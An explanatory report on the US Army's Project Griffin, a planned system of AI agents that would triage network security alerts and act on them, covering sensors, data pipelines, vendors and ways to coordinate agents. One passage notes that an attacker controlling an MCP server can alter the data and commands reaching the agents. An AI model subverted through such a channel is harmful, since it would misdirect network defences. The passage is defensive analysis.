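# Project Griffin: the US Army's planned system of AI agents for reading network sensor data and responding to attacks

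## What is Project Griffin, and why does the Army want it?

Project Griffin is a US Army pilot project to build a system of AI agents that defends the Army's computer networks. The Army calls the planned system the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It wants IRON to take in alerts from its security tools, work out which point to real attacks, and respond at once, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network or blocking hostile traffic. The Army asked industry for proposals in August 2026. In October, it picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the work, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

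The data comes from sensors, which are software or hardware that record activity on a computer or network, such as a monitor on a laptop or the log of a firewall. When that activity matches a rule or looks abnormal, a security tool sends an alert. Some alerts are false positives, meaning that no attack has taken place. For example, an administrator may have logged in at an odd hour, or a backup job may have copied many files at once. Human analysts usually sort the alerts by opening each one, looking up the machine and its user, and deciding what to do. In IRON, AI agents would take over much of this work. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. It might query a log, use the result to choose a second query, and then send a command to a firewall.

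IRON would cover only the Army's part of the Department of War Information Network (DoWIN), the US military's network, which many officials and reporters still call by its older name, DODIN. The Army Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM) runs and defends the Army's part. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, put the number of cyber attacks at 1.2 million a day, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*. AFCEA's account doesn't define an attack, and a count that high almost certainly includes automated probes that fail at the first step.

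The Army describes IRON as a "core decision-making context filter" for "Take Action" activities in its call for solutions, which IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* summarises. This means that when suspicious behaviour crosses a set threshold, IRON would examine the circumstances, apply the Army's policies, and send orders to tools the Army already has. It would also open a service ticket to record each action. The design follows a principle called zero trust, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. A zero-trust network checks every request and assumes that an intruder may already be inside, so the Army needs to find and contain intruders quickly as well as keep them out.

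### The exercise behind the project

The idea for Griffin came out of a half-day tabletop exercise that the Army held with technology executives at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis without touching real systems. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) counts 14 executives, while DefenseScoop later reported 15 companies. The lower number is probably right, because Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* names twelve companies and mentions two more that asked for anonymity. The figure of 15 may come from confusion with a September 2025 exercise on AI in the Army generally, which about 15 chief executives attended.

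The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, designed the scenario. In it, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, later described the scenario as thousands of autonomous attacks arriving at once. The Army asked its guests which existing products could help and what to do about its mix of old and new systems, whose uneven modernisation leaves weak points. Axios reported that much of the discussion was about new AI models that speed up the discovery of software flaws. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

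Officials came away with a list of capabilities or efforts worth pursuing. Pugh's office counted 17 to 20, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says*. Eubank counted 19, none of them a specific product. The Army then cut the list to three efforts and put them under one programme, the Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems (ARDS). Griffin is the first. The second would use AI agents to deceive attackers, for instance by feeding them false information. The third would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and vendors.

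Project Griffin also appears under other names: Breaking Defense uses "ARDCS", and AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* uses "ARDIS".

The exercise is weak evidence that the Army needs IRON. Its scenario assumed that human defenders were too slow, which is the claim in question, and the guests included CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all of which sell security products or services. The exercise does explain why the Army looked for commercial products to adapt and skipped the usual years of writing requirements. Pugh said at the time that the aim was to find capabilities that already existed, and the Army talked about piloting them within 30 to 90 days.

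### Who does what

Pugh advises the Secretary of the Army on cyber matters and certifies the cyber budget. ARDS is his programme, and he wants monthly updates on each of its three efforts, with the people who can remove obstacles attending. He does not handle the purchasing himself. Col. David Bergmann, the project manager for cyber warfare, leads the pilot, and the Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground issued the call on behalf of Bergmann's office and its parent organisation. Wayne Sok, the product manager for defensive cyber warfare, has done much of the explaining to industry.

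ARCYBER will operate the finished system. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Eubank has given the job to Task Force Secure, a unit under a lieutenant colonel. This unit is separate from Task Force Lexington, which ARCYBER set up in April 2026 to build and train its own agents. Lexington's agents are already working on the military network. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* put the number of "agentic mission elements" at 17 in August. Griffin will therefore not be the Army's first use of cyber agents, and what Lexington has learned may matter as much to IRON as anything the vendors bring. How the two efforts will fit together is not public.

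The Army's October statements describe Griffin as "SI-enabled" because the Trump administration prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The term means AI and doesn't indicate how capable the system is.

### Too much data, too little time

The Army says its sensors produce more data than analysts can read and piece together in time, and that its present defences are too slow. Sok told industry in August that the Army analyses and responds to threats "at the human speed" and that "we need it to do it at the machine speed."

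The two complaints call for different remedies. ARCYBER's own data platform, Gabriel Nimbus, illustrates the first. It collects data well, but a captain on its team told Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, that it was hard to make sense of so much data quickly enough. ARCYBER therefore added NimbusAI, which identifies threats and shows them to a soldier, who decides how to intercept them. If that works, it solves much of the reading problem without taking the decision away from a person. A system that also acts is justified only if the second complaint is true and attackers move so fast that waiting for a soldier to decide would allow too much damage.

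Breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, is the usual measure of an intruder's speed. An intrusion is far easier to contain before that move. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the 2025 average for criminal groups at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In its 2018 report, the average was 1 hour 58 minutes. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remedy it in sixty. A team that met all three targets would now, on average, finish half an hour after the intruder had reached a second machine. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, called the rule "kind of dead" in an interview for *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

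Those averages mostly describe people with good tools, and AI agents are faster. Meyers said a human attacker at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent issues about 1,500, or one every two to three seconds. In an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent whose first attempt failed switched to another method after 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds in July 2026. Its target was a honeypot, a decoy that a defender leaves open to watch attackers. Nobody was trying to stop the agent, so its time is closer to a minimum than to a typical case.

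The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit whose volunteers find and report software flaws, published an unusually candid record of how long it took to respond to a break-in in September 2026. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers' AI agent used two unpatched flaws in DIVD's ticketing system to gain full control within seconds. According to DIVD's timings, relayed by Columbus, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response, and nine more hours to contain it. The attack on Amazon's decoy took less time than DIVD needed for detection alone. But detection was only about one per cent of DIVD's 28 hours. Nearly all the rest was spent deciding what to do and doing it, which is the work Griffin would automate.

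DIVD's experience may apply only partly to the Army, which has standing regional and global cyber centres, whereas DIVD's volunteers had to gather in person before they could contain the attack. The Army has published no comparable timings for its own analysts, so outsiders cannot estimate how many minutes or hours IRON would save. There may also be some delay that no software can remove. After the April exercise Eubank distinguished human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed", and much of DIVD's delay was organizational. An agent that can isolate a computer in a second saves little time if it must wait until morning for an officer's approval. The Army has only partly settled its policy on how much IRON may do without that approval.

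The evidence on attackers also has weaknesses. Most of it comes from companies that sell fast defences, and fast attacks make better stories than slow ones. CrowdStrike could watch the four AI-run campaigns in its October report because the attackers had left their tools exposed on the open internet, so its sample leans towards careless attackers. AI-run intrusions also seem to have been fairly rare as late as the summer. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Meyers spoke of 26 in 30 days. But their number is growing quickly, and by November CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many in the second half of 2026 as in the whole of the first.

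Not every AI-run attack finishes in minutes. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a breach of a company network that took AI agents just under ten hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*). Unit 42 estimated that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Unit 42 had to correct its account a day after publishing it, to make clear that the incident was not a ransomware attack. Even so, ten hours is enough time for an alert human team to step in.

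The evidence that fits the Army's case least well comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and the median time for that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the fall not to AI but to the first group's tendency to install the second group's malware in advance. The median time that intruders spent in a network before anyone found them rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Mandiant also declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Its data predate the agent campaigns of 2026, so they cannot establish what is happening now. The espionage figure still matters, because foreign spies are among the attackers an army should worry about most. According to Kutscher,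 they favour routers and other equipment at the edge of a network, where the usual monitoring software does not run. IRON, as the Army describes it, starts from an alert, so its faster response would not help against an intruder who has spent four months in a network without raising one.

The argument from speed is therefore weak for quiet intrusions but strong for noisy, fast ones that existing tools already detect, where a few simple actions in the first half hour could prevent most of the damage.

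### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Griffin is part of a larger bet that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers. Pugh concedes that opinion is divided, but he told Breaking Defense that "it has to be more advantageous for defenders". He added that a defender who ignores AI is at a huge disadvantage. That is a good reason to adopt it, but attackers could still gain more than defenders even if everyone does.

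Microsoft's latest annual security review, however, found that attackers are getting the benefits of AI first, and that stealing data, finding passwords and moving between machines now take minutes instead of days (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). Defenders used to fix critical flaws and let small ones wait, but Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said attackers can now use AI to chain seemingly insignificant flaws into something serious. Old networks are most at risk, and the military has put off maintenance for three decades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

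Mistakes also matter more for defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try the next one. Stanton has to consider the infantryman whose radio depends on the network, and he says he will not allow an agent onto it if its operators don't understand what it is doing. ARCYBER is similarly careful. Eubank said in August that humans still answered for all risk, and AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* quotes him on why that is hard to sustain: the agents "move a lot faster than humans move". This caution is sensible, but it means defenders will tend to run the same technology more slowly than attackers.

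Optimists reasonably reply that the new attacks are mostly old attacks done faster. Meyers says the agents he has watched use known weaknesses, and Microsoft's testers blame too many accounts with too much standing access, a failure such teams have exploited for years. Defenders can fix these problems with or without AI. That is good news for the Army, but it slightly weakens the case for Griffin, because patching and tighter permissions might provide some of the benefit the Army hopes to get from fast agents.

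The defender's other advantage is that it owns the network. An attacker has to probe the network to learn its layout, and each probe may leave a trace in a log. Microsoft (2026) ranks the ability to connect such traces across computers, user accounts, email and cloud services among the strongest advantages a defender controls, because some patterns are visible only when the records are combined. AI agents could be very good at this cross-checking, provided the Army can get the records to them.

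## What sensor data would the agents read?

The Army has not published a list of the sensors that would feed IRON. Its call for solutions mentions only "numerous sensors" and alerts from "various sources". DefenseScoop reported that the call also names two products, Tychon and Microsoft Defender, but as examples of tools that would carry out IRON's commands. IRON would probably use many of the sensors already on the Army's network, because the Army wants it to work with existing tools. Contract notices and vendor documents describe those sensors in more detail.

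### What sensors record and what they miss

Large organisations mostly rely on five kinds of sensor, each with its own gaps:

| Sensor | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint monitor (software on a laptop or server) | Programs that start, files that change, connections the computer opens | Equipment that cannot run the software, such as most routers and printers; anything an intruder does after disabling it |
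| Network traffic sensor | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much; sometimes the content | The content of encrypted traffic; traffic on stretches of network without a sensor |
| Firewall | Connections allowed or blocked at a boundary | Movement inside the boundary; attacks that use permitted connections |
| Identity and login records | Who logged in, from where and to what; failed attempts; changes to permissions | Whether the person typing a correct password is its owner |
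| Cloud logs | Administrators' commands, access to stored files, the creation of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) | Most activity inside a virtual machine; any log that nobody has switched on |

One kind of record is rarely enough to identify an attack. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to log in as a supply clerk, copies a hacking tool to the clerk's laptop and uses it to reach a server. The login record would show a correct password and an unfamiliar location, the endpoint monitor would record a program new to the laptop, and a network sensor would record a connection to a server the clerk doesn't normally use. The clerk could be travelling, the program could be an update, and the server could belong to a new assignment, but all three events within two minutes would be hard to explain innocently.

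The Army's endpoint monitors are its best-documented sensors. *Army Endpoint Security Solution 2.0* (2025), a brochure from ECS, the contractor that runs them, reports that they cover 750,000 desktops, servers and virtual machines and block 1.5 million malicious events a month. That is about 50,000 a day, far fewer than the 1.2 million daily attacks that McPhail cited. The two counts probably measure different things, since firewalls would stop most simple probes before they reached a computer.

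ECS's figure also means ordinary security software already stops a great deal without an AI agent. IRON would be more useful for ambiguous cases like the clerk's laptop, where a fixed rule would either miss the attack or block too much legitimate work.

### From event to alert

Sensors record an enormous amount of data, most of it routine. An official at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, estimated that every email left log records on about 100 devices, according to Federal News Network's *DoD begins use of specialized cloud for big data analytics* (2014). DISA is now planning a new contract for the Army's endpoint security. CLEATUS's *Endpoint Security Event Management* (2026), an AI-written summary of the contract notice, gives the required capacity as up to 50,000 events a second. At that rate, a day would produce 4.3 billion events.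 Several steps reduce this volume to alerts that a person or an agent can read.

Sensors first forward their events to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable central store for security logs. Archer (2026), in *NETCOM pushes global integration to secure Army's cyber edge*, lists a unified SIEM among the services that NETCOM provides across the Army. GovConWire's *DISA Seeks Sources for $850M Army Endpoint Security Management Requirement* names some of the software that DISA expects to use in the next version. Apache Kafka holds events in a queue so that a sudden burst does not overwhelm the system, and Cribl filters events and routes them to different stores. Filtering saves money, but whoever configures it has to guess which events will matter later. An agent investigating an attack cannot look up events that the system has discarded.

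The system then converts the events to a common format. One product may record a user's name where another records only a numerical network address, and the two may write the time differently. According to CLEATUS's summary, the data must be converted to formats that ARCYBER has approved. Errors in this step can have serious consequences. For example, if a software update renames a field, a rule that searches for the old name stops matching without producing an error message.

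The next type of data is context, such as who owns the machine, what it does and whether it has known weaknesses. IC News' *DISA seeks endpoint security event management sources* reports that the planned contract covers asset management and links to the Army's identity services, which could supply much of this information. The case of the clerk's laptop would be more urgent if the server at the other end controlled logins for a whole base or lacked a recent security patch, even though the original events would be the same.

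The system can now look for signs of attack in two main ways. Rules describe known patterns, such as a word processor starting a command window. Anomaly detection compares activity with what is usual for that machine or user. NETCOM has used machine learning for this since it launched an analysis platform called Edge in October 2024. *Data-driven innovations in AI/ML capabilities are forging NETCOM's future* (Landin, 2025) lists network beacons as one of the first targets of this work. A beacon is a signal that an infected computer sends to an attacker's server, often at regular intervals, to request instructions. The regular timing makes beacons detectable, but legitimate software also checks for updates on a schedule.

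Detection rules miss techniques that nobody has written a rule for, and attackers change their techniques. Buttrey (2018), in *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber Data*, raised this as a problem for ARCYBER's analysts. Anomaly detection can catch new techniques, but it also flags harmless new activity and may treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder has been in the network for months.

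Finally, the system groups related alerts into one case, usually because they involve the same machine or account, or occur close together in time. The clerk's three alerts would become a single case with much stronger evidence than any of them alone. If the grouping is too strict, an agent may open three weak cases and dismiss each one. If it is too loose, unrelated activity ends up in the same case and the agent may isolate the wrong computer.

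### Gabriel Nimbus and its AI tools

ARCYBER already brings much of this data together in Gabriel Nimbus. In November 2021, AFCEA's *Technology at the Heart of Army Defensive Cyber Improvements* described it as a platform that takes in raw data, enriches it and stores it for analysis. At the time, it ran on the unclassified and Secret networks, and the Army planned to extend it to Top Secret. Analysts also use it to watch for insiders who misuse their access.

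The platform has grown since then. In AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who then commanded ARCYBER, said the Army had doubled its storage and the number of endpoints that sent it logs in nearly real time. She gave no starting figure for either, so we can't tell from this what share of the network the platform covers.

ARCYBER has added two AI tools to the platform. NimbusAI picks out threats for a soldier to act on. GuardianGPT is a chat interface where a soldier can ask questions in ordinary English, such as which computers contacted a suspicious address overnight, without writing a database query.

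The Army has published no measurement of the time these tools save. Garrett mentions petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and quotes a captain who said NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many", but doesn't give hours saved or error rates. The nearest published claim comes from US Cyber Command, a separate organisation that serves the whole military. One of its senior officials said generative AI had cut the time needed to analyse malicious traffic from days and weeks to hours and minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring*. This claim is too vague to support an estimate for ARCYBER, and it covers only the analysis.

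There are reasons to expect IRON to draw on Gabriel Nimbus, although public summaries of the call do not mention it. The planned endpoint contract would feed the platform, and the office managing the platform in December 2025 also employed Sok, who now presents Griffin to industry (Morgan, 2025, *PM Defensive Cyber Operations Aligns with Continuous Transformation*). However, IRON may get its first warning elsewhere. ECS's diagrams label the data for Gabriel Nimbus's analytics "archival", which suggests that the platform is better suited to searching past activity than to passing on urgent alerts. The Army could send alerts to IRON straight from the SIEM and let the agents search Gabriel Nimbus for past activity.

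The October award fits that arrangement but does not confirm it. Harper quotes a World Wide Technology executive who said the company was working with another firm, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. The executive did not name the data sources. The connections will use application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. With such connections, an agent can query records where they are stored, so IRON may not need its own copy of all of them.

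### Alerts or raw data?

The Army wants IRON to "ingest and analyze security alerts from various sources in near real-time", according to the text that IC News reproduced. DefenseScoop describes the system more broadly, as agents that take in feeds from the sensors themselves. These could be very different systems, because one that reads only alerts would miss the clerk's intruder if no rule or anomaly detector flagged the login, the unfamiliar program or the connection to the server.

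An agent could still make good use of raw data once it had a case to investigate. Starting from one alert on the laptop, it could search for other computers that had run the same program, including those that had raised no alert. A single detection might then help it uncover a whole intrusion, provided the Army gives the agents access to the underlying logs as well as the alerts.

Task Force Lexington's agents search the network for ARCYBER every day, looking for intruders who have triggered no alert, according to DefenseScoop. The Army also has Panoptic Junction, an AI tool that identifies potential threats. Pugh now wants it to act on what it finds, according to AFCEA. If the Army let these systems send their findings to IRON as alerts, IRON would depend less on conventional detection rules. No official has said publicly that the Army will do this.

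A simpler remedy is to make the existing tools more sensitive so that they raise more alerts. IRON could then catch more attacks, but it would also have to sort through many more false alarms.

No published figure defines "near real-time", and every step before the alert takes time. Grouping is a particular problem because the system has to wait for related alerts to arrive. A five-minute wait would be tolerable if an intruder took 29 minutes to reach a second machine, the average CrowdStrike reports, but much too long if the intruder took 27 seconds. A sensible design might act immediately on the most certain single alerts and wait for more evidence on the rest.

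### Missing, late and contradictory data

Barrett compared investigating a network without the right sensors to "walking into an empty room". Some Army organisations had run their own networks separate from the main one, and when ARCYBER responded to an incident on one of them, it had to start collecting data after the incident. The Army has since been merging those networks into one, partly so that ARCYBER can monitor them consistently.

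Even on the main network, some computers will have no working monitoring software. According to CLEATUS's summary, the contractor's target is to have healthy monitoring software on 85 to 95 per cent of active endpoints. If ECS's count of 750,000 is still roughly right, the contractor could meet that target with 37,500 to 112,500 machines lacking it at any time. Those percentages also exclude devices the Army doesn't know it has.

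That makes the inventory important. *Device Pillar*, the National Security Agency's guidance on devices in a zero-trust network, calls for a list of every authorised device with its owner and patch status, and for blocking anything not on the list. It recommends network scans and log analysis to find equipment that a manual count has missed. Old equipment may be unable to run a modern monitor even when the Army knows about it, and Stanton's three decades of postponed maintenance have presumably left plenty of it. Network sensors can provide some of the missing data, but they record only what such a device sends and receives. A wrong entry in the inventory may do more harm than a missing one, because an agent might disconnect a server that a whole unit needs if the inventory lists it as a spare laptop.

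Data can also arrive late. A laptop that has been offline may upload hours of events when it reconnects, and cloud services often deliver logs after a delay. Units in the field have the worst connections. AFCEA's *TNA Solutions Showcase 2024* (2024) lists analyzing sensor data in a "degraded and congested environment" among the problems the Army wanted industry to help solve. An agent needs to check when an event happened as well as when its record arrived, or it could isolate a computer that a technician had already repaired.

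Sensor records also often seem to contradict each other, though some of them don't. One monitor may record that it quarantined a malicious file and another that the file ran. Both records can be accurate if the file ran for a second before the first monitor caught it. Network addresses don't always identify a single machine, because a network can give the same address to one machine in the morning and another in the afternoon. According to Archer, the Army's technology plans include support for 252,000 virtual desktops in Microsoft's cloud. A virtual desktop may no longer exist when an agent reads an alert about it. The Army's single directory of users and devices should help agents match such records to the right person.

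Missing data is more dangerous than contradictory data because an agent can easily mistake it for a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent dismisses the alert about the clerk's login because it finds no other suspicious activity on the laptop. That reasoning is sound only if the endpoint monitor was working, and the intruder may have switched it off. IRON would need to be told whether each sensor is working, along with its alerts, and to treat missing data from a broken sensor as a reason for suspicion or at least for asking a human.

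Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are also trying to find the gaps before an attack. Their project, Aegis-4, uses four AI agents to plan a network's defence. One agent works out which data would reveal an adversary's expected behaviour, and another checks whether the sensors are in the right places to collect it. Aegis-4 is still a research project, but the Army could do the same exercise by hand for each type of attack it wants IRON to stop.

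Any such map of the Army's sensors may soon need revising, because DISA plans a contract that would merge work two companies now do and add a central SIEM in Microsoft's government cloud. The existing systems at the regional cyber centres would remain. GovConWire reported an expected start of March 2027, and according to CLEATUS's summary, the system must be fully operational within 180 days of the award. DISA was still collecting white papers in October 2026, so the dates could slip. The vendors may therefore have to connect the pilot to one set of data systems and then adapt IRON to another.

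## How would the agents be coordinated, and what would running them cost?

The Army has published no diagram of IRON and no list of the agents it would contain. Officials speak of an "ecosystem of agents", and Sok told industry that Griffin would combine several products, according to DefenseScoop. Making these products work as one system requires orchestration: dividing each case among agents and tools, passing results between them and settling conflicts. The text that IC News reproduced lists what IRON must do but does not assign the tasks to particular agents. The Army also wants open API standards, which should let it replace one vendor's agent without rebuilding the rest.

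The Army's description of IRON as the "core decision-making context filter" is the best clue to the design, and suggests that many agents may investigate but a single component decides which commands go out. That is a lot to infer from one phrase, and the vendors may have proposed something else.

ARCYBER has described its own agents in more detail. According to Lawrence, Task Force Lexington has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles such as network analyst and exploitation analyst. Those roles copy the jobs on a human team, but IRON need not do the same. People specialise partly to limit how much each of them has to learn, whereas one language model can read a firewall log and a login record equally well.

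### What the vendors would supply

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has not described its part in the pilot. World Wide Technology, which is working with Crogl to build the links between agents and tools, has added only that the prototype resembles work it is doing for the Air Force, according to Harper.

Crogl sells software that investigates security alerts. Crogl says the product looks up the computer and its user, uses the endpoint monitor to see which program started which, checks the login records, and searches long-term storage for anything the SIEM did not keep. It records every query and result, and an analyst then decides what to do. The customer chooses the language model. MSSP Alert's *Crogl offers MSSPs a free version* lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic as options, along with open models on the customer's own computers, and the product can run on a network with no internet connection.

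Crogl also advertises that it queries each tool in the tool's own format, so the customer doesn't have to convert all its data first. *Crogl*, a profile by the analyst firm Intellyx, explains that the software turns each alert into a query that fits the tool being searched. That would be useful on a network as mixed as the Army's. A renamed field would still be a risk, because the agent has to know the field names each tool uses for users and machines. The latest version connects to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, in Microsoft's government cloud, where DISA plans to put a central SIEM.

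One unnamed defence organisation uses the product on 60,000 alerts a month, and Crogl, the vendor, estimates the benefit as equivalent to six full-time analysts. Working normal hours, six analysts would each have to clear about one alert a minute to handle that many. Most of the alerts may take only seconds to dismiss, or analysts may never have opened them without the software. Crogl's estimate doesn't include an error rate.

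The larger gap is that Crogl describes a product that leaves the decision to an analyst, whereas the Army wants IRON to act. Either another component would have to turn the product's findings into commands, or the companies would have to extend the product.

The links between agents and tools would partly use MCP. A small program called an MCP server sits in front of a tool and publishes a list describing each operation the tool offers and the inputs it needs. The agent reads the list, picks an operation and sends a request, such as a search for one user's logins over the past hour. The server runs the search and returns the result. *Orchestrating the Agentic SOC* (2026), a vendor's guide from Palo Alto Networks, uses the term "integration tax" for the older way of working, in which security teams had to build custom connections and repair them after each upgrade. If five agents each needed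 a custom link to 20 tools, engineers would maintain 100 links. With a shared standard, they would maintain 25 connectors, one for each agent and each tool.

MCP standardises requests and replies, but it doesn't decide which of two agents is right or stop them from giving the same firewall opposite orders. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point warn in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that MCP also creates a new target, because an attacker who controls an MCP server can alter the data and commands that pass through it.

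### Pipelines, lead agents and shared case files

The simplest way to coordinate agents is a fixed pipeline, in which engineers decide the order of work in advance. In the case of the supply clerk whose stolen password let an intruder onto a laptop, one agent might discard obvious false alarms, another collect the login, endpoint and network records, another give a verdict and another choose a response. Each agent receives only what the previous one passed on. Verdicts seldom conflict because each question goes to a single agent, but this also means that no other agent catches an early mistake. If the collecting agent overlooks the login from an unfamiliar location, the judging agent will see only an unknown program and a new connection, and may well attribute them to an update and a new assignment. When one agent crashes, every case behind it waits, so a pipeline needs a time limit after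 which the system restarts the agent or hands the case to a person.

Aegis-4, the Carnegie Mellon planning system built under Maj. Gabrielle Nesburg of the US Air Force, seems to run four agents in a fixed order (Weingartner, 2026, *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow*). One describes the network and the mission it supports, and another works out what commanders need to know about a likely adversary. Their results go to the other two agents, which choose the data to collect and check where the sensors are placed. The fixed order makes sense because each job depends on the one before, although Weingartner doesn't explain how the agents exchange results. Defenders compared Aegis-4 with their usual manual planning at a US Cyber Command event, but Weingartner gives no scores. Aegis-4 is only a partial model for IRON, because a planner can take an afternoon and a person can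 read the plan before anyone uses it, whereas IRON may have half a minute.

A lead agent is more flexible. It reads the case, decides which questions to assign to specialist agents, and assigns more once it has their answers. In the case of the clerk's laptop, it could request the login, endpoint and network records at the same time, find the connection to the server and send another agent to examine it. *CORTEX* (2025), a research system for sorting alerts, has a similar structure. One agent picks a line of investigation, others query the logs, and a coordinating agent weighs the evidence and decides.

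The lead agent also settles disagreements, ideally by examining the evidence and not just counting opinions. It can give a failed specialist's task to another specialist, but if the lead itself fails, the whole case stops. The usual remedy is to save the lead's notes outside the agent so that a replacement can continue from them. A less obvious problem is that everything passes through the lead, which may leave out a detail that a specialist needed.

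Agents can also work as peers around a shared case file that each of them reads and adds to. Nothing gets lost in a hand-off, and if one agent crashes, the others can carry on from the file. However, every agent has to read the whole file, including parts that don't concern it. Peers also need a way to settle disagreements, such as a vote or a designated judge, and a way to claim tasks so that two agents don't do the same work while another task goes undone. When agents read one another's conclusions, they tend to agree with what is already written and can pick up each other's bad habits.

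AIDA, a recent system for sorting alerts, addresses that problem with four roles and a case file that agents can add to but never overwrite (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). The Strategist decides what evidence to collect and proposes a verdict. The Executor runs the searches. The Adversary then looks for evidence against the verdict or for important gaps. It sees the evidence and the verdict but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the Strategist's mistakes. The Judge accepts one side or asks for another round of investigation. It requires concrete evidence of malice to send an alert to an analyst, and either a positive sign that the activity was harmless or a reasonably complete search to close one.

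In one test case, the Strategist classified seven mail logins within three minutes as an attack, with 95 per cent confidence. The Adversary pointed out that they all came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting, and the Judge closed the alert. Over 1,247 alerts, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time. By contrast, when Tsegai and colleagues had a single agent review its own verdicts, it corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

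AIDA's handling of failures is also worth copying. Its Executor, which is ordinary software with no language model, retries searches that fail for a temporary reason and records a failed search differently from one that found nothing. An agent that confuses the two could declare the clerk's laptop safe because a database was offline.

None of these designs fully prevents conflicting commands, because agents working on different cases can also interfere with each other. One agent might cut a laptop off from the network while another, working on a different alert, is still copying evidence from it. If the agents come from different vendors, they may have no information about each other. A sensible system would send all commands through one component that tracks what is already under way on each machine, which fits the Army's talk of a "core". With that component in place, IRON could use a pipeline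 for common, simple alerts and a lead agent for the few that need a proper investigation.

### Are several agents better than one?

Several agents cost more than one, so the extra agents need to improve the results. Experiments suggest that they often don't.

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT. It tested single agents and four types of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, design and task. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of steps. On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but results varied widely with the task and the type of team. In financial analysis, a team under a lead agent scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, agents that worked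 separately without communicating averaged 17 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a single agent.

The financial questions were easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft, each step depended on the last, and the teams spent their effort exchanging messages about a job that one agent could finish in three moves. Responding to an intrusion involves both kinds of work. Agents can read the clerk's login, endpoint and network records in parallel, but they have to follow the intruder step by step, from the laptop to a server and on to the next machine.

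Teams also gained little once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since Kim and colleagues ran their tests, so single agents now pass that level on more kinds of work. This probably weakens the case for using teams to get better answers.

Kim and colleagues measured the extra work created by the agents' errors as a factor of 17.2 for separate agents that nobody checked and 4.4 for a team with a lead agent. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the errors mainly wasted computing.

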